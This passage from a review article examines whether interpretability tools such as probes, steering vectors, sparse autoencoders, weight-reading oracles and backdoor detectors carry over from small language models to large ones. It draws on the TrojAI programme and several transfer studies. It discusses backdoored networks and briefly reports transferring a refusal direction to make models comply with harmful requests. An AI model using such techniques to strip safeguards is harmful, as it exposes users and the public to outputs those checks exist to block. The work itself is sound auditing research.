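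*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests were consistently more than 98% accurate on held-out data from their training distribution, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, across all the models and sizes tested. The probes had apparently learned trigger words and typical phrasings of instructions instead of harmfulness. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that prompting the model to classify the input before the probe reads its activations makes the two classes easier to separate across datasets, even when the category names in the prompt are meaningless. The paper does not claim that this eliminates the drop in accuracy.

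A test can expose a shortcut only if it includes cases where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. So the developer has to suspect the shortcut or vary the test cases widely enough to catch it by luck.

### Simplified models that looked faithful

Explanations can fail in the same way as detectors. Researchers often simplify a model before interpreting it, for instance by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. They then study this simplified version, called a *proxy*, in place of the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a proxy that matches the original model on familiar inputs also matches it on unfamiliar ones.

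Two-layer transformers were trained to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten levels deep. The models learned to track the nesting depth in the first layer and to look back to the latest unmatched bracket in the second. They were almost perfect on arrangements of brackets absent from training, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, keeping only four dimensions. The resulting proxy made almost the same predictions as the original model on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the proxy often failed where the original still worked, so somebody studying the proxy would have underestimated the original.

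Another simplification produced the opposite error. It made the proxy put all its attention on the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it out. The proxy stayed faithful to the original model on new arrangements, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. Passing one test on unfamiliar inputs therefore did not guarantee passing another. This simplification did not depend on any data, so fitting the proxy to a narrow set of examples cannot be the only cause of these errors.

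The results were similar but less uniform for somewhat larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Proxies matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but about equally well on more deeply nested Java. The gap was widest where the model had to close a bracket or repeat an earlier name. In one model, a single attention head seemed to handle much of the repetition. Simplifying it cut agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. All these models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time, so the study does not show how large the effect would be in a modern language model.

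The directions that vary most in a model are not necessarily the ones it needs for difficult cases, which may partly explain the gap. In a small network studied in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), keeping the two directions of greatest variation preserved an easy feature perfectly, but a harder feature stayed at chance until at least four directions were kept.

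The same concern applies to the more sophisticated proxies researchers now use. A *transcoder* is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that imitating each MLP well does not guarantee preserving the whole model's behaviour. Transcoders' errors in reproducing MLP outputs fell between those of two alternatives built from the model's own neurons, yet substituting transcoders changed the model's predictions substantially more than any neuron-based alternative did.

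Some proxies are built so that they must match the original model on a given prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that adds correction terms for whatever the transcoders miss, so agreement on that prompt is not evidence that the explanation is right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) therefore treats the resulting causal diagram as a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the original model.

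Unlike a detector of hidden behaviour, a proxy can be checked on a model of any size without anyone labelling that model first. The right answer for a proxy is whatever the original model does, so researchers can run both on new inputs and compare them. They still need to choose inputs that matter, and an auditor worried about rare behaviour may not know which those are.

Researchers may also be able to repair a proxy without labels. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that new kinds of text rotate the set of directions a model mainly uses, so a sparse autoencoder trained on the old text no longer lines up with them. Their method rotates the autoencoder's directions to match and then refits them, using about 2,000 unlabelled activations.

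Replacing a model's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction changes the model's prediction loss. On prompts designed to provoke false statements, the repair reduced this change by 96% in GPT-2 small (from 0.0406 to 0.0017), by 35% in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and by only 8% in a Llama model with 8 billion. The Llama autoencoder came from another group, and three models are too few to establish a trend. Still, anyone who had tested the repair only on GPT-2 small would have greatly overestimated its effect on the larger models.

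## Are large models enough like small ones inside for a tool to carry over?

A tool built on a small model can work unchanged on a larger one only if the two models represent and compute things in much the same way, or if somebody can translate between them. The evidence that they are similar is fairly good for simple circuits and for single directions in the activations. It is much weaker for anything more complicated, and some mechanisms seem to appear only in larger models.

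### The same steps in different places

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for similarity between circuits in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They searched for circuits in Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and at many points during training. The four tasks were easy enough for nearly all of these models, and included the name-completion task and finishing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

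The important attention heads appeared after similar amounts of training at every model size. Induction heads, which continue a sequence the model has seen earlier in the text, appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the heads that copy the right name appeared after 2 to 8 billion. Tigges and colleagues worked out how the 160-million-parameter model picks the right name. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to direct attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name or lowers the score of the repeated one. The same steps explained most of the behaviour in the larger models, although those also used a type of head that the 160-million-parameter model did not.

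Individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion training tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, but the model still did the task equally well. Circuits also had more components in larger models, though they can make up a smaller share of the network. Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits included 29% to 32% of all connections in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model but only about 3% in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. A tool that learned from small models to keep a fixed number of components would probably keep too few in a large model, while one that learned to keep a fixed percentage would keep far too many.

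Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that whether two models have the same circuit depends on what "the same" means. Components in two models may do the same job, sit at the same depth, emerge at the same stage of training, connect to the same kinds of component, or occupy the same region of weight space. Trott examined timing and depth for heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and nine copies of each that differed only in random seed.

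These heads appeared after around 2 billion tokens of training in all four sizes, slightly earlier and more strongly in the larger ones. Their positions were much less consistent. Even among copies of the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads were sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4, so a tool that had learned to rely on a particular layer could fail on another model of the same size. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not how they affect the output.

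Tigges and Trott both studied models within one family, and circuits seem to vary more between families. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, in which groups of attention heads share some of their weights. Cutting accuracy on simple facts by 80% required removing 50 heads from the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model but only one from the 1.5-billion Qwen model. The location of the important heads also varied within the Qwen family. Removing every attention head in the first layer cut accuracy by 36% in the 0.5-billion model, 97% in the 1.5-billion model and 93% in the 7-billion model.

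Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data, so the attention design may not be the cause. The control experiments removed heads from other layers, so the larger Qwen models may need their first layer for everything, not just for facts. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) also describes models of about a billion parameters whose circuits for the same tasks differ, and warns that if these differences persist at 70 billion, each frontier model would need its own analysis.

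### How to translate between two models

The usual way to convert one model's activations into another's is to fit a linear map:

1. Choose a layer in each model.
2. Run both models on the same unlabelled text and record the activations that each produces. This gives many pairs (x, y), with x from the smaller model and y from the larger.
3. Find the matrix P and offset b that make xP + b as close as possible to y across all the pairs. P can have more columns than rows, so the models can have different widths.
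4. Use the map to move the tool.

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It is usually the difference between two average activations, so the offset cancels and a steering vector v becomes vP in the larger model. Suppose the smaller model has two numbers per activation, the larger has three, and the rows of P are (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 1, 0). The vector (2, 0) then becomes (1.2, 0, 1.6).

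Moving a probe to the larger model requires a second map, from the larger model to the smaller. The larger model's activations go through this map and then into the original probe. A sparse autoencoder needs both maps, one to convert the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space and the other to convert the autoencoder's reconstruction back. Because the maps are linear, multiplying them into the autoencoder's weights produces a new autoencoder for the larger model without further training.

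*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) tested all three on pairs of models from the same family, with the maps fitted on ordinary web text. Probes transferred well. On average over eight classification tasks, a probe moved from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 160-million-parameter one was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model.

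Steering vectors transferred between models with mixed results. Chen and colleagues took vectors that make a model reply in a given language and transferred them from a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters to one with 9 billion. The transferred German vector produced German 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the larger model's own vector. The transferred Greek vector produced Greek 4% of the time, compared with 87% for the larger model's own. Vectors for languages more common in web text generally transferred better. Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred poorly, perhaps because they depend on special chat tokens that were absent from the text used to fit the map between models.

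Autoencoders did worst. The Gemma autoencoder failed to explain 21% of the variation in the smaller model's activations and 42% in the larger model's. One reason is that a moved autoencoder can use only as many independent directions as the smaller model has, so it misses what the larger model stores in its extra dimensions. In the Pythia pair, starting from a moved autoencoder took 30% to 50% less computation to reach a high level of accuracy than training from scratch, but it still required training on the larger model.

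### A test on 110 pairs of models

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (November 2026) report a much larger test. They used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and moved three tools from each model to every other, making 110 ordered pairs. The tools were a direction that makes a model refuse requests, a scorer for how likely a candidate answer is to be correct, and a probe for whether a review is positive.

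For refusal and correctness, they measured how much of the effect of the target's own tool the moved tool reproduced:

recovery = (E_moved − E_none) / (E_own − E_none)

where E is the effect with the moved tool, with no tool and with the target's own tool. If a model refuses 2% of harmless requests normally, 52% with its own refusal direction and 27% with the moved one, recovery is 50%.

The results depended heavily on the text used to fit the map:

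| Text used to fit the map | Refusal (recovery) | Correctness on science questions (recovery) | Correctness on common misconceptions (recovery) | Sentiment (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions from nine fields | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same questions, plus prompts of the tool's kind from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
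| The same questions, plus unlabelled prompts from the tool's own datasets | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

The target models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise recovery to 102%. The map had been fitted on ordinary questions, including 600 from the science dataset, but recovery on that dataset was only 16% because the correctness tool takes a question followed by a candidate answer, and the map had been fitted without answers.

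Armstrong and colleagues also tested random directions, including some from the source model moved through the same map, and these recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. Such controls matter because, as they note, an earlier study by Syed found that a moved direction for misaligned behaviour changed a model about as much as random directions did.

Model size made little difference for refusal. The direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 101% of the effect in the 70-billion-parameter one. For correctness on science questions, source models with at least 2.6 billion parameters all gave a recovery of 86% or more, but results from the two smallest ranged from −25% to 89%. In those two models, the correctness direction had barely improved on the model's ordinary answers or had made them worse, so there was little or no improvement for the map to transfer.

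The refusal result is also less useful than it looks, because somebody had to choose which prompts were harmful, and a direction built directly in the target from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%. Moving the other two tools did save labels, and the moved direction for science questions was worth about 25 labelled questions in the target. But Armstrong and colleagues used the target's own refusal direction to decide how strongly to steer the target and, for one model, at which layer. An auditor with no working tool for the target could not do that. The auditor also could not simply copy the settings from a smaller model, since *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) finds that steering a model's language is effective in four families but works best at quite different layers.

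Other researchers have had less success. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) describes transferring a refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to make other models comply with harmful requests. It worked on 84% to 89% of requests in two larger Llama models but only 20% to 29% in two Qwen models. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal transferred concept directions between five models and got the intended effect 71% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models' own directions produced the intended effect only 68% of the time, so there was little effect to transfer.

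### What the coverage score can and cannot warn of

Armstrong and colleagues also propose a way to predict when a moved tool will fail, without labels from the target model. They fit their maps by ridge regression, which adds a penalty of strength k to keep the maps' entries small. The penalty shrinks a map most along directions in which the source model's activations hardly vary on the text used for fitting. If s is the total squared variation along one of these directions, the penalty multiplies the map along that direction by s/(s + k).

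The *coverage score* c is the length of the tool's direction after this shrinkage, divided by its original length. Suppose the direction is made up of two perpendicular parts of equal length, and the text varies a great deal along one (s = 99k) and not at all along the other. The map keeps 99% of the first part and none of the second, so c is about 0.70.

They prove that if the two models' activations are related linearly, apart from random noise, the angle θ between the moved tool and the target's own (on average over the noise) satisfies

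sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

Here κ is at least 1, and it is larger when the true relationship between the models preserves the tool's direction less well than other directions. Refusal scored 0.88 on the ordinary questions, which allows an angle of up to 28° even if κ is 1. Adding the refusal prompts raised the score to 0.995, which lowers that limit to below 6°. If κ is 3, a score of 0.995 limits the angle to about 17°, and a score of 0.88 sets no limit.

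The score works roughly like a threshold. Refusal directions with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. So a low score is a good reason not to trust a transferred tool.

A high score is much weaker evidence because, apart from the choice of penalty, it is calculated only from the source model and the text. It would be almost the same if the target model represented the concept quite differently, or not at all. When Armstrong and colleagues kept the fitting text fixed, the score had essentially no correlation with which pairs of models did well on refusal (−0.05). Calculating the score also requires knowing what kind of text the tool needs, and an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour may not know that.

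They suggest a second check, this time using the target model. It replaces some of the target's activations with translated ones from the source and measures how much the target's predictions change. When the map had been fitted only on ordinary questions, choosing the source that changed each target's predictions least raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source for each target would have given 80%.

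### Why this does not settle the matter for complex meta-models

A probe or steering vector uses one direction, so the map can be badly wrong in other directions without affecting it. Armstrong and colleagues' general map captured about 47% of the variation in the target's activations on new questions at middle depth, which was enough to transfer some tools quite well. But Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles take in several whole activations at once, and the answer to a question may lie in the variation that the map misses. An oracle also has no single direction from which to calculate a coverage score.

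Even a close overall match between two models' activations may not be enough for a tool to carry over, because it can leave errors that matter. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one. The translated activations pointed in nearly the right direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. But when they replaced the larger model's activations with the translated ones, the share of its responses that contained the right answer fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. Correcting the activations' length raised this only to 0.8%. Reinserting the larger model's own activations did no harm, so the replacement procedure did not cause the drop. However, the study tested only one pair of models, and the larger one could hardly do the task to begin with.

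Whether a tool carries over to another model may depend more on the type of question it answers than on how complex it is. Whether a request is harmful, an answer is correct or a review is positive depends on the text and is the same whichever model reads it, but whether a model is lying or has a backdoor depends on the model. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested a property that depends on the model, training probes to predict whether a model would itself answer a question correctly. On other models, the probes were 66% accurate, barely better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome.

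Usama and Chang also compared how 14 models arrange the same questions in their activations, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. Similarity averaged 0.875 in the layers before information about correctness appeared and 0.274 in the layers after. This suggests that a tool that reads how a model encodes its input is more likely to carry over than one that reads what the model is about to do. But high similarity doesn't prove that models have learned the same things, since in a separate comparison models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612.

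*Universal Activation Verbalizer* trained a reader on a Llama model's activations, froze it, and carried it over to a model from another family, Qwen, by training only a new adapter. The transferred reader's answers were about as close to the reference answers as those of a reader trained fully for the Qwen model (0.347 against 0.344 on a measure of similarity in meaning). But each layer of a model also needs its own adapter, and the training questions were about text the model had just read. Such questions have known answers for a model of any size, unlike questions about hidden behaviour.

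### Toy models as laboratory animals

Researchers who work on toy models sometimes compare them to laboratory animals. Many drugs that work in mice fail in people, but medicine still needs mice because they allow controlled experiments that are impossible in people. Similarly, researchers can trace every step of a small network trained on a simple logical function and check whether their methods recover what it computes. They can then test which lessons hold in larger models.

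This is a good argument for developing tools on small models, but it doesn't justify skipping later tests on large ones, just as success in mice doesn't justify skipping trials in people. The comparison is also weaker for interpretability, because a doctor can usually tell whether a patient has recovered, but nobody has the ground truth for a large model's natural behaviour.

The main objection is that small models lack some mechanisms found in larger ones. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) looked for planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models were given sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", a model must already represent "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when that was correct, while the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always chose "a".

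Hanna and Ameisen found features in the 14-billion-parameter model that represented the planned word and made "an" more likely. Switching these features off made the model worse at choosing "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had the beginnings of the same mechanism, and strengthening their planning features greatly improved their choices. The smallest models seldom had any planning features active. Not knowing the planned word doesn't fully explain this, because in a similar task, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

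Longer-range planning may require even more capable models or different training. When completing rhyming couplets, even the large Qwen models rarely chose the earlier words in a line to fit the upcoming rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did this. After a line ending in "grab it", a "rabbit" feature was active before the model wrote the next line, and this feature influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

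A probe could easily miss this kind of change. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes find information about upcoming text in all three model families it examines, increasingly so in larger models. But changing the activations at a particular place altered what the model went on to write only at certain sizes and in certain architectures. A probe trained on a smaller model might therefore detect information that the model never uses, and give the same reading on a larger model that does use it to plan.

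## Can a model that reads weights be trained on small networks and used on large ones?

A probe or steering vector can carry over to another model if a single direction does, but a tool that reads weights takes in a whole network, so any change in width, depth or training alters much of its input. Such tools can work well on tiny networks, but there seems to be no published case of one trained on small networks working on a large language model. In the largest test of trained backdoor detectors, run by a US government programme, weight analysis became less effective as the networks grew.

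### Turning compiled weights back into programs

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, later had more success than Baker at recovering programs from Tracr networks. They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled each into a transformer, and trained another transformer, the decompiler, to reverse the process. The decompiler receives one token for each weight matrix, containing a list of the matrix's numbers and a few more that give its shape, position and function. It then writes the program piece by piece, choosing an operation and up to three inputs for each line.

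The decompiler reproduces over 30% of programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs behave like the originals. These two main results come from different tests on 1,000 new programs. In one test, the decompiler predicted each piece of code from the correct code before it. In the other, it had only its own earlier output to continue from.

| Result | Given the correct preceding code | Working from its own output |
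|---|---|---|
| Exactly the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Code that runs | 60% | 91% |
| Same behaviour as the original | 41% | 73% |

Only the right-hand column resembles real use, because someone decompiling an unknown network has no correct code to give the decompiler. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that the decompiler did better on behaviour in that column because it could keep later lines consistent with its own earlier choices. One of its programs replaced negative numbers with zero where the original took absolute values, but the two programs did the same thing because the variable was never negative.

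Matching behaviour is easier because many programs behave alike. In a sample of 10,000 generated programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs. About 5% were exact duplicates, and the test programs presumably came from the same generator, so some may also have appeared in the training data. A program can also match a network's behaviour but describe the wrong mechanism, which matters if the aim is to learn how the network works.

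Compiled networks are much easier to decompile than trained ones, because the few nonzero entries in their weights correspond closely to steps in the program. Gradient descent, the usual training method, produces dense weights without this obvious correspondence. Thurnherr and Riesen propose training the decompiler on compiled networks that gradient descent has compressed, as a step towards ordinary trained networks. But Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting network no longer matched its program exactly, so programs might be less reliable labels for compressed networks.

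Size is another obstacle. The best decompiler had about 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it could read. At that ratio, reading a model with 7 billion parameters would take a decompiler with 7 trillion.

### Extracting programs without a trained reader

Ordinary training can still produce networks that implement short programs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted such programs from small GPT-2-style transformers without training a model to read weights. They first rewrote each transformer as a program in a variant of RASP, with variables that hold readable quantities such as the token at each position. The rewriting is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each of the network's normalisation steps, which rescale activations.

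The rewritten program includes every route that information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with depth. Huang and colleagues therefore expand and prune it in stages, removing parts that make little difference to the network's predictions. Where possible, they replace the remaining matrices with simple operations, such as "attend to the previous position".

One task was to find the most frequent character in a string. A network with one layer and four attention heads corresponded to a program of 56 lines, and a network with four layers corresponded to one of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced each program to three lines, which count the characters and choose the most frequent.

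Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. Success depended heavily on whether the network could handle longer inputs than those it had trained on. They trained networks on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 51 to 150. Among algorithmic tasks such as sorting and copying, the method worked for all eight on which a network passed this test and for none of the other three. Among formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules, it worked for 9 of the 14 on which a network passed and for none of the other three.

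Huang and colleagues argue that the networks that failed on longer inputs probably contain no short program. That is plausible, but extraction also failed for five networks that did handle longer inputs, so a failed extraction does not prove that there was no program. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a program, for instance when a linear operation cannot replace the normalisation.

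This approach avoids the main weakness of the trained decompiler. It needs no labelled networks, because it checks the extracted program against each network's own predictions, and there is no gap between training and use. But it must start again for every network, and it has so far worked only on small networks that each perform one task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple program, although parts of one might be. The program they extracted for copying strings works the same way as the induction heads in real language models.

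### Weight Oracles

Kabra and colleagues also trained a reader, but theirs answers questions in English instead of producing a program. The reader is Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The target networks are transformers with one layer, two attention heads and a residual stream eight numbers wide. Each reads four tokens and sorts the sequence into one of ten classes.

The weights enter the language model in four steps:

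1. Cut each of the target's weight matrices into rows of 8 or 16 numbers.
2. Use a learned linear layer to expand each row to 2,048 numbers, the size of one token inside the language model.
3. Add a learned tag that identifies the matrix the row came from.
4. Place these "weight tokens" before the question.

To test whether a language model could use weights in this form, Kabra and colleagues first trained one to multiply a matrix by a vector. Its accuracy stayed at about 10%, the level of guessing, for roughly 2,000 training steps and then rose abruptly to about 92%. Without the tags, it never learned the task because it could not distinguish the matrix from the vector.

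They then had the model compute a whole MLP block at once, and its accuracy stalled at 45% because of the residual-stream shortcut described earlier. They checked which inputs were driving the model's learning and found that the normalisation weights had disproportionate influence, while the matrices it was supposed to read had comparatively little.

The solution was to have the language model do only the multiplications by weight matrices. It makes five separate passes for each run of the target network, one per multiplication. Ordinary code handles the steps in between, including normalisation and the MLP's nonlinear function. The simulation was then 99% accurate on networks the language model had not seen in training.

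This result shows that a language model can take in weights in a form it can use. Ordinary code combined the steps, so the result is not evidence that the model understands how a network works. The multiplications are also trivial for a computer, as Kabra and colleagues point out.

### Training on harmless faults

To detect backdoors, Kabra and colleagues trained an oracle to answer 17 questions about a network's weights, such as whether the MLP has dead neurons or whether one pathway through attention dominates. None of the networks used for training had backdoors. Some were normal, and others had faults such as enlarged attention weights, dead neurons, random noise or no training at all. In one group, a particular token pushed the network towards a particular class wherever the token appeared.

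That last fault is very close to a simple backdoor. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that it is the nearest thing to one in the training data, and say the test measures transfer from harmless shortcuts to backdoors. The similarity makes the result less surprising than if the training faults had all been things like noise and dead neurons.

To test a network, they asked 13 of the questions and combined the answers into one suspicion score. The oracle's AUROC was 0.93 (plus or minus 0.04 over five runs) when every backdoor worked through attention in the standard way. It fell to 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor. The table below compares this oracle with a handmade statistic based on attention weights and with a version of the oracle that started from the simulator's weight-reading layers.

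| Kind of backdoor | Oracle | Handmade statistic | Oracle started from the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, through attention | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Through attention, but trained to look normal to statistical detectors | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Through attention, but much fainter | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Mostly bypassing attention | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The handmade statistic was slightly better than the oracle on the standard backdoor but no better than guessing on two of the others. The oracle was more consistent, which is useful when nobody knows what kind of backdoor to expect. But the test included only 50 backdoored networks, probably about a dozen of each kind, so small differences mean little.

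The oracle responds to statistical traces, especially in the attention weights. Kabra and colleagues describe what it learned as a heuristic specific to one pathway, and they do not think it learned what a backdoor is. A linear probe on the oracle's early layers had an AUROC of 0.88, which means much of the signal needs little further processing. The researchers did not test whether a much smaller detector, trained on the same faults, would do as well as a 3-billion-parameter language model.

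### Why learning to simulate made detection worse

Starting from the simulator lowered the AUROC on the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73, although it seems reasonable to expect a model that can simulate a network to be better at diagnosing it.

Kabra and colleagues explain this by the difference between the two tasks. To simulate a network, the model has to multiply a matrix by a particular vector. Most of the diagnostic questions are about the matrix itself, such as whether its values are unusually large or whether one direction dominates, and can be answered without any multiplication.

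The simulator's training still helped on questions about the attention pathway it had learned to compute. For example, it raised the AUROC by 0.10 on a question about that pathway's strength. The training made results worse on questions about how a network differed from the simulator's training networks. Those were all normally trained, but diagnosis depends on recognising abnormal networks.

On the standard backdoor, however, starting from the simulator raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.97. A developer who tested only that kind would have kept the change and ended up with a detector that was useless against the fainter backdoors.

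### What larger targets would require

The oracle has about 1.5 million times as many parameters as each network it reads. Its input format would also have to change a good deal for larger targets. Under the one-token-per-row scheme, the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small would take about 83,000 tokens, and each token would hold 768 or 3,072 numbers instead of 8 or 16. Even with a new format, training would require thousands of networks of that size with known faults.

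Kabra and colleagues suggest compressing the weights first, but they have not tested whether traces of a backdoor would survive. Bulut's one-page summaries are an extreme form of compression, and they preserved traces of some backdoors in models with up to a billion parameters. However, they require the original model for comparison, while a Weight Oracle doesn't.

### General-purpose models fill in meanings from memory

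Training a special reader might be unnecessary if general-purpose language models could already read weights. Takehi and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra can do this to some extent. According to the summary in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, it identified the game a small network had been trained to play. It also edited 0.016% of the weights of a 0.8-billion-parameter language model, which raised that model's score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. It could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users, but it could once it was allowed to inspect their attention patterns.

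*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* tests the reading part of this ability in a different model, Claude Opus 5.5. The targets were image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude received all of a network's weights as text and had to work out what the network had learned, without tools or the names of the datasets and classes.

Some of its calculations were impressive. It correctly inferred that one network had stopped training after about three updates. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it found that the output weights fell into two groups, one for vehicles and one for animals.

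The most informative experiment changed only the order of the network's classes. Claude still found the two groups in their new positions, but it named the classes as if they were in CIFAR-10's usual order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all nine wrong. It had read the grouping from the weights but taken the names from its memory of CIFAR-10.

Unfamiliar data led to similar mistakes. Claude mistook networks trained on photographs of fast food for CIFAR-10 networks. It also concluded with 70% confidence that a 99.57%-accurate network trained on satellite images had learned to recognise animals. Claude labelled that network's output for trees "frog", apparently because it had found a feature that responded to dark green.

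The weights did influence the answers. Given the same prompt and a network of the same shape, Claude described greyscale pen strokes when the network had trained on Japanese characters and colour photographs when it had trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the experiments were run only once, and Claude had no calculator to work through the 125,000 numbers, so the results don't rule out that it could trace a network's computation. But they show that a correct answer about a familiar network is weak evidence that the reader understood the weights.

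This could be a serious problem with large language models, whose internal features have no standard list of names. A model that reads weights could find a real pattern but assign it a familiar, wrong meaning, and an auditor would have no correct labels to check it against. Bulut's test carried less of this risk because it involved only detecting whether a model had a backdoor, not interpreting its parts.

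### How the TrojAI programme tested detectors

Classifiers trained to detect backdoors, often called trojans in this literature, have a longer record. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on many small networks, some with backdoors and some without. It learned a set of inputs to give each network, then classified the network from its outputs rather than its weights. Its average AUROC was about 0.97, and it also did well on kinds of attack absent from its training. Langosco and colleagues' later classifier, which read weights, did much worse on unfamiliar backdoors.

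IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a much larger test in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The programme's testers built 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. The networks ranged from ones with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their tasks included classifying images, answering questions, playing simple games and detecting malware.

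The programme ran in rounds, each with its own kind of network. Research teams received a labelled reference set to train their detectors on, then submitted the detectors as software. The testers ran this software on hidden networks, using machines with no internet connection, so the teams could not inspect the test networks or adjust their answers by hand. In most rounds, the testers also ran the best detectors on a second hidden set. For official results, the software also had to be able to retrain itself on a new collection of similar networks.

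Labels became scarcer as the networks grew:

| Round | Labelled networks for training | Hidden test networks |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Text sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 |
| Question-answering models, August 2023 | 120 | 240 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 |
| Large language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 |

Trained detectors need many examples. One team found that its detector for image classifiers gained about 10% in accuracy for every tenfold increase in the number of networks it was trained on. If the same holds for large language models, a detector trained on only a dozen would be far less accurate than it could be.

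The labelled networks also covered very few of the possible ones. For the image-classification round of February 2021, Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings the testers could vary allowed about 900 million different networks. Their analysis of how those settings affected detectors used about 300. About half the networks in the programme had backdoors. The same detector's flags would be correct far less often among networks where backdoors are rare.

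### Running detectors on other rounds' networks

To find out how specialised the detectors were, the testers ran those submitted to each of three image classification rounds (2, 3 and 4) on the networks from the other two. This was a fairly easy test of transfer, because all three rounds involved the same general task.

Most detectors that did well in their own round did noticeably worse in the others. For example, one team's round 3 detectors did poorly on rounds 2 and 4, and another team's round 4 detectors did not do well on the earlier rounds.

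A team led by Perspecta got the best results, and its detectors became more general over time. Its round 2 detectors worked a little on round 3 and poorly on round 4. Some of its round 3 detectors also did well on round 2, but none did well on round 4. Some of its round 4 detectors did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3.

Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme, but the improvement was mostly on older networks, whose labelled examples the team could already study. A detector trained on small models and used on a larger one has to work on networks its developers have not seen. None of the team's round 2 or round 3 detectors did well on round 4.

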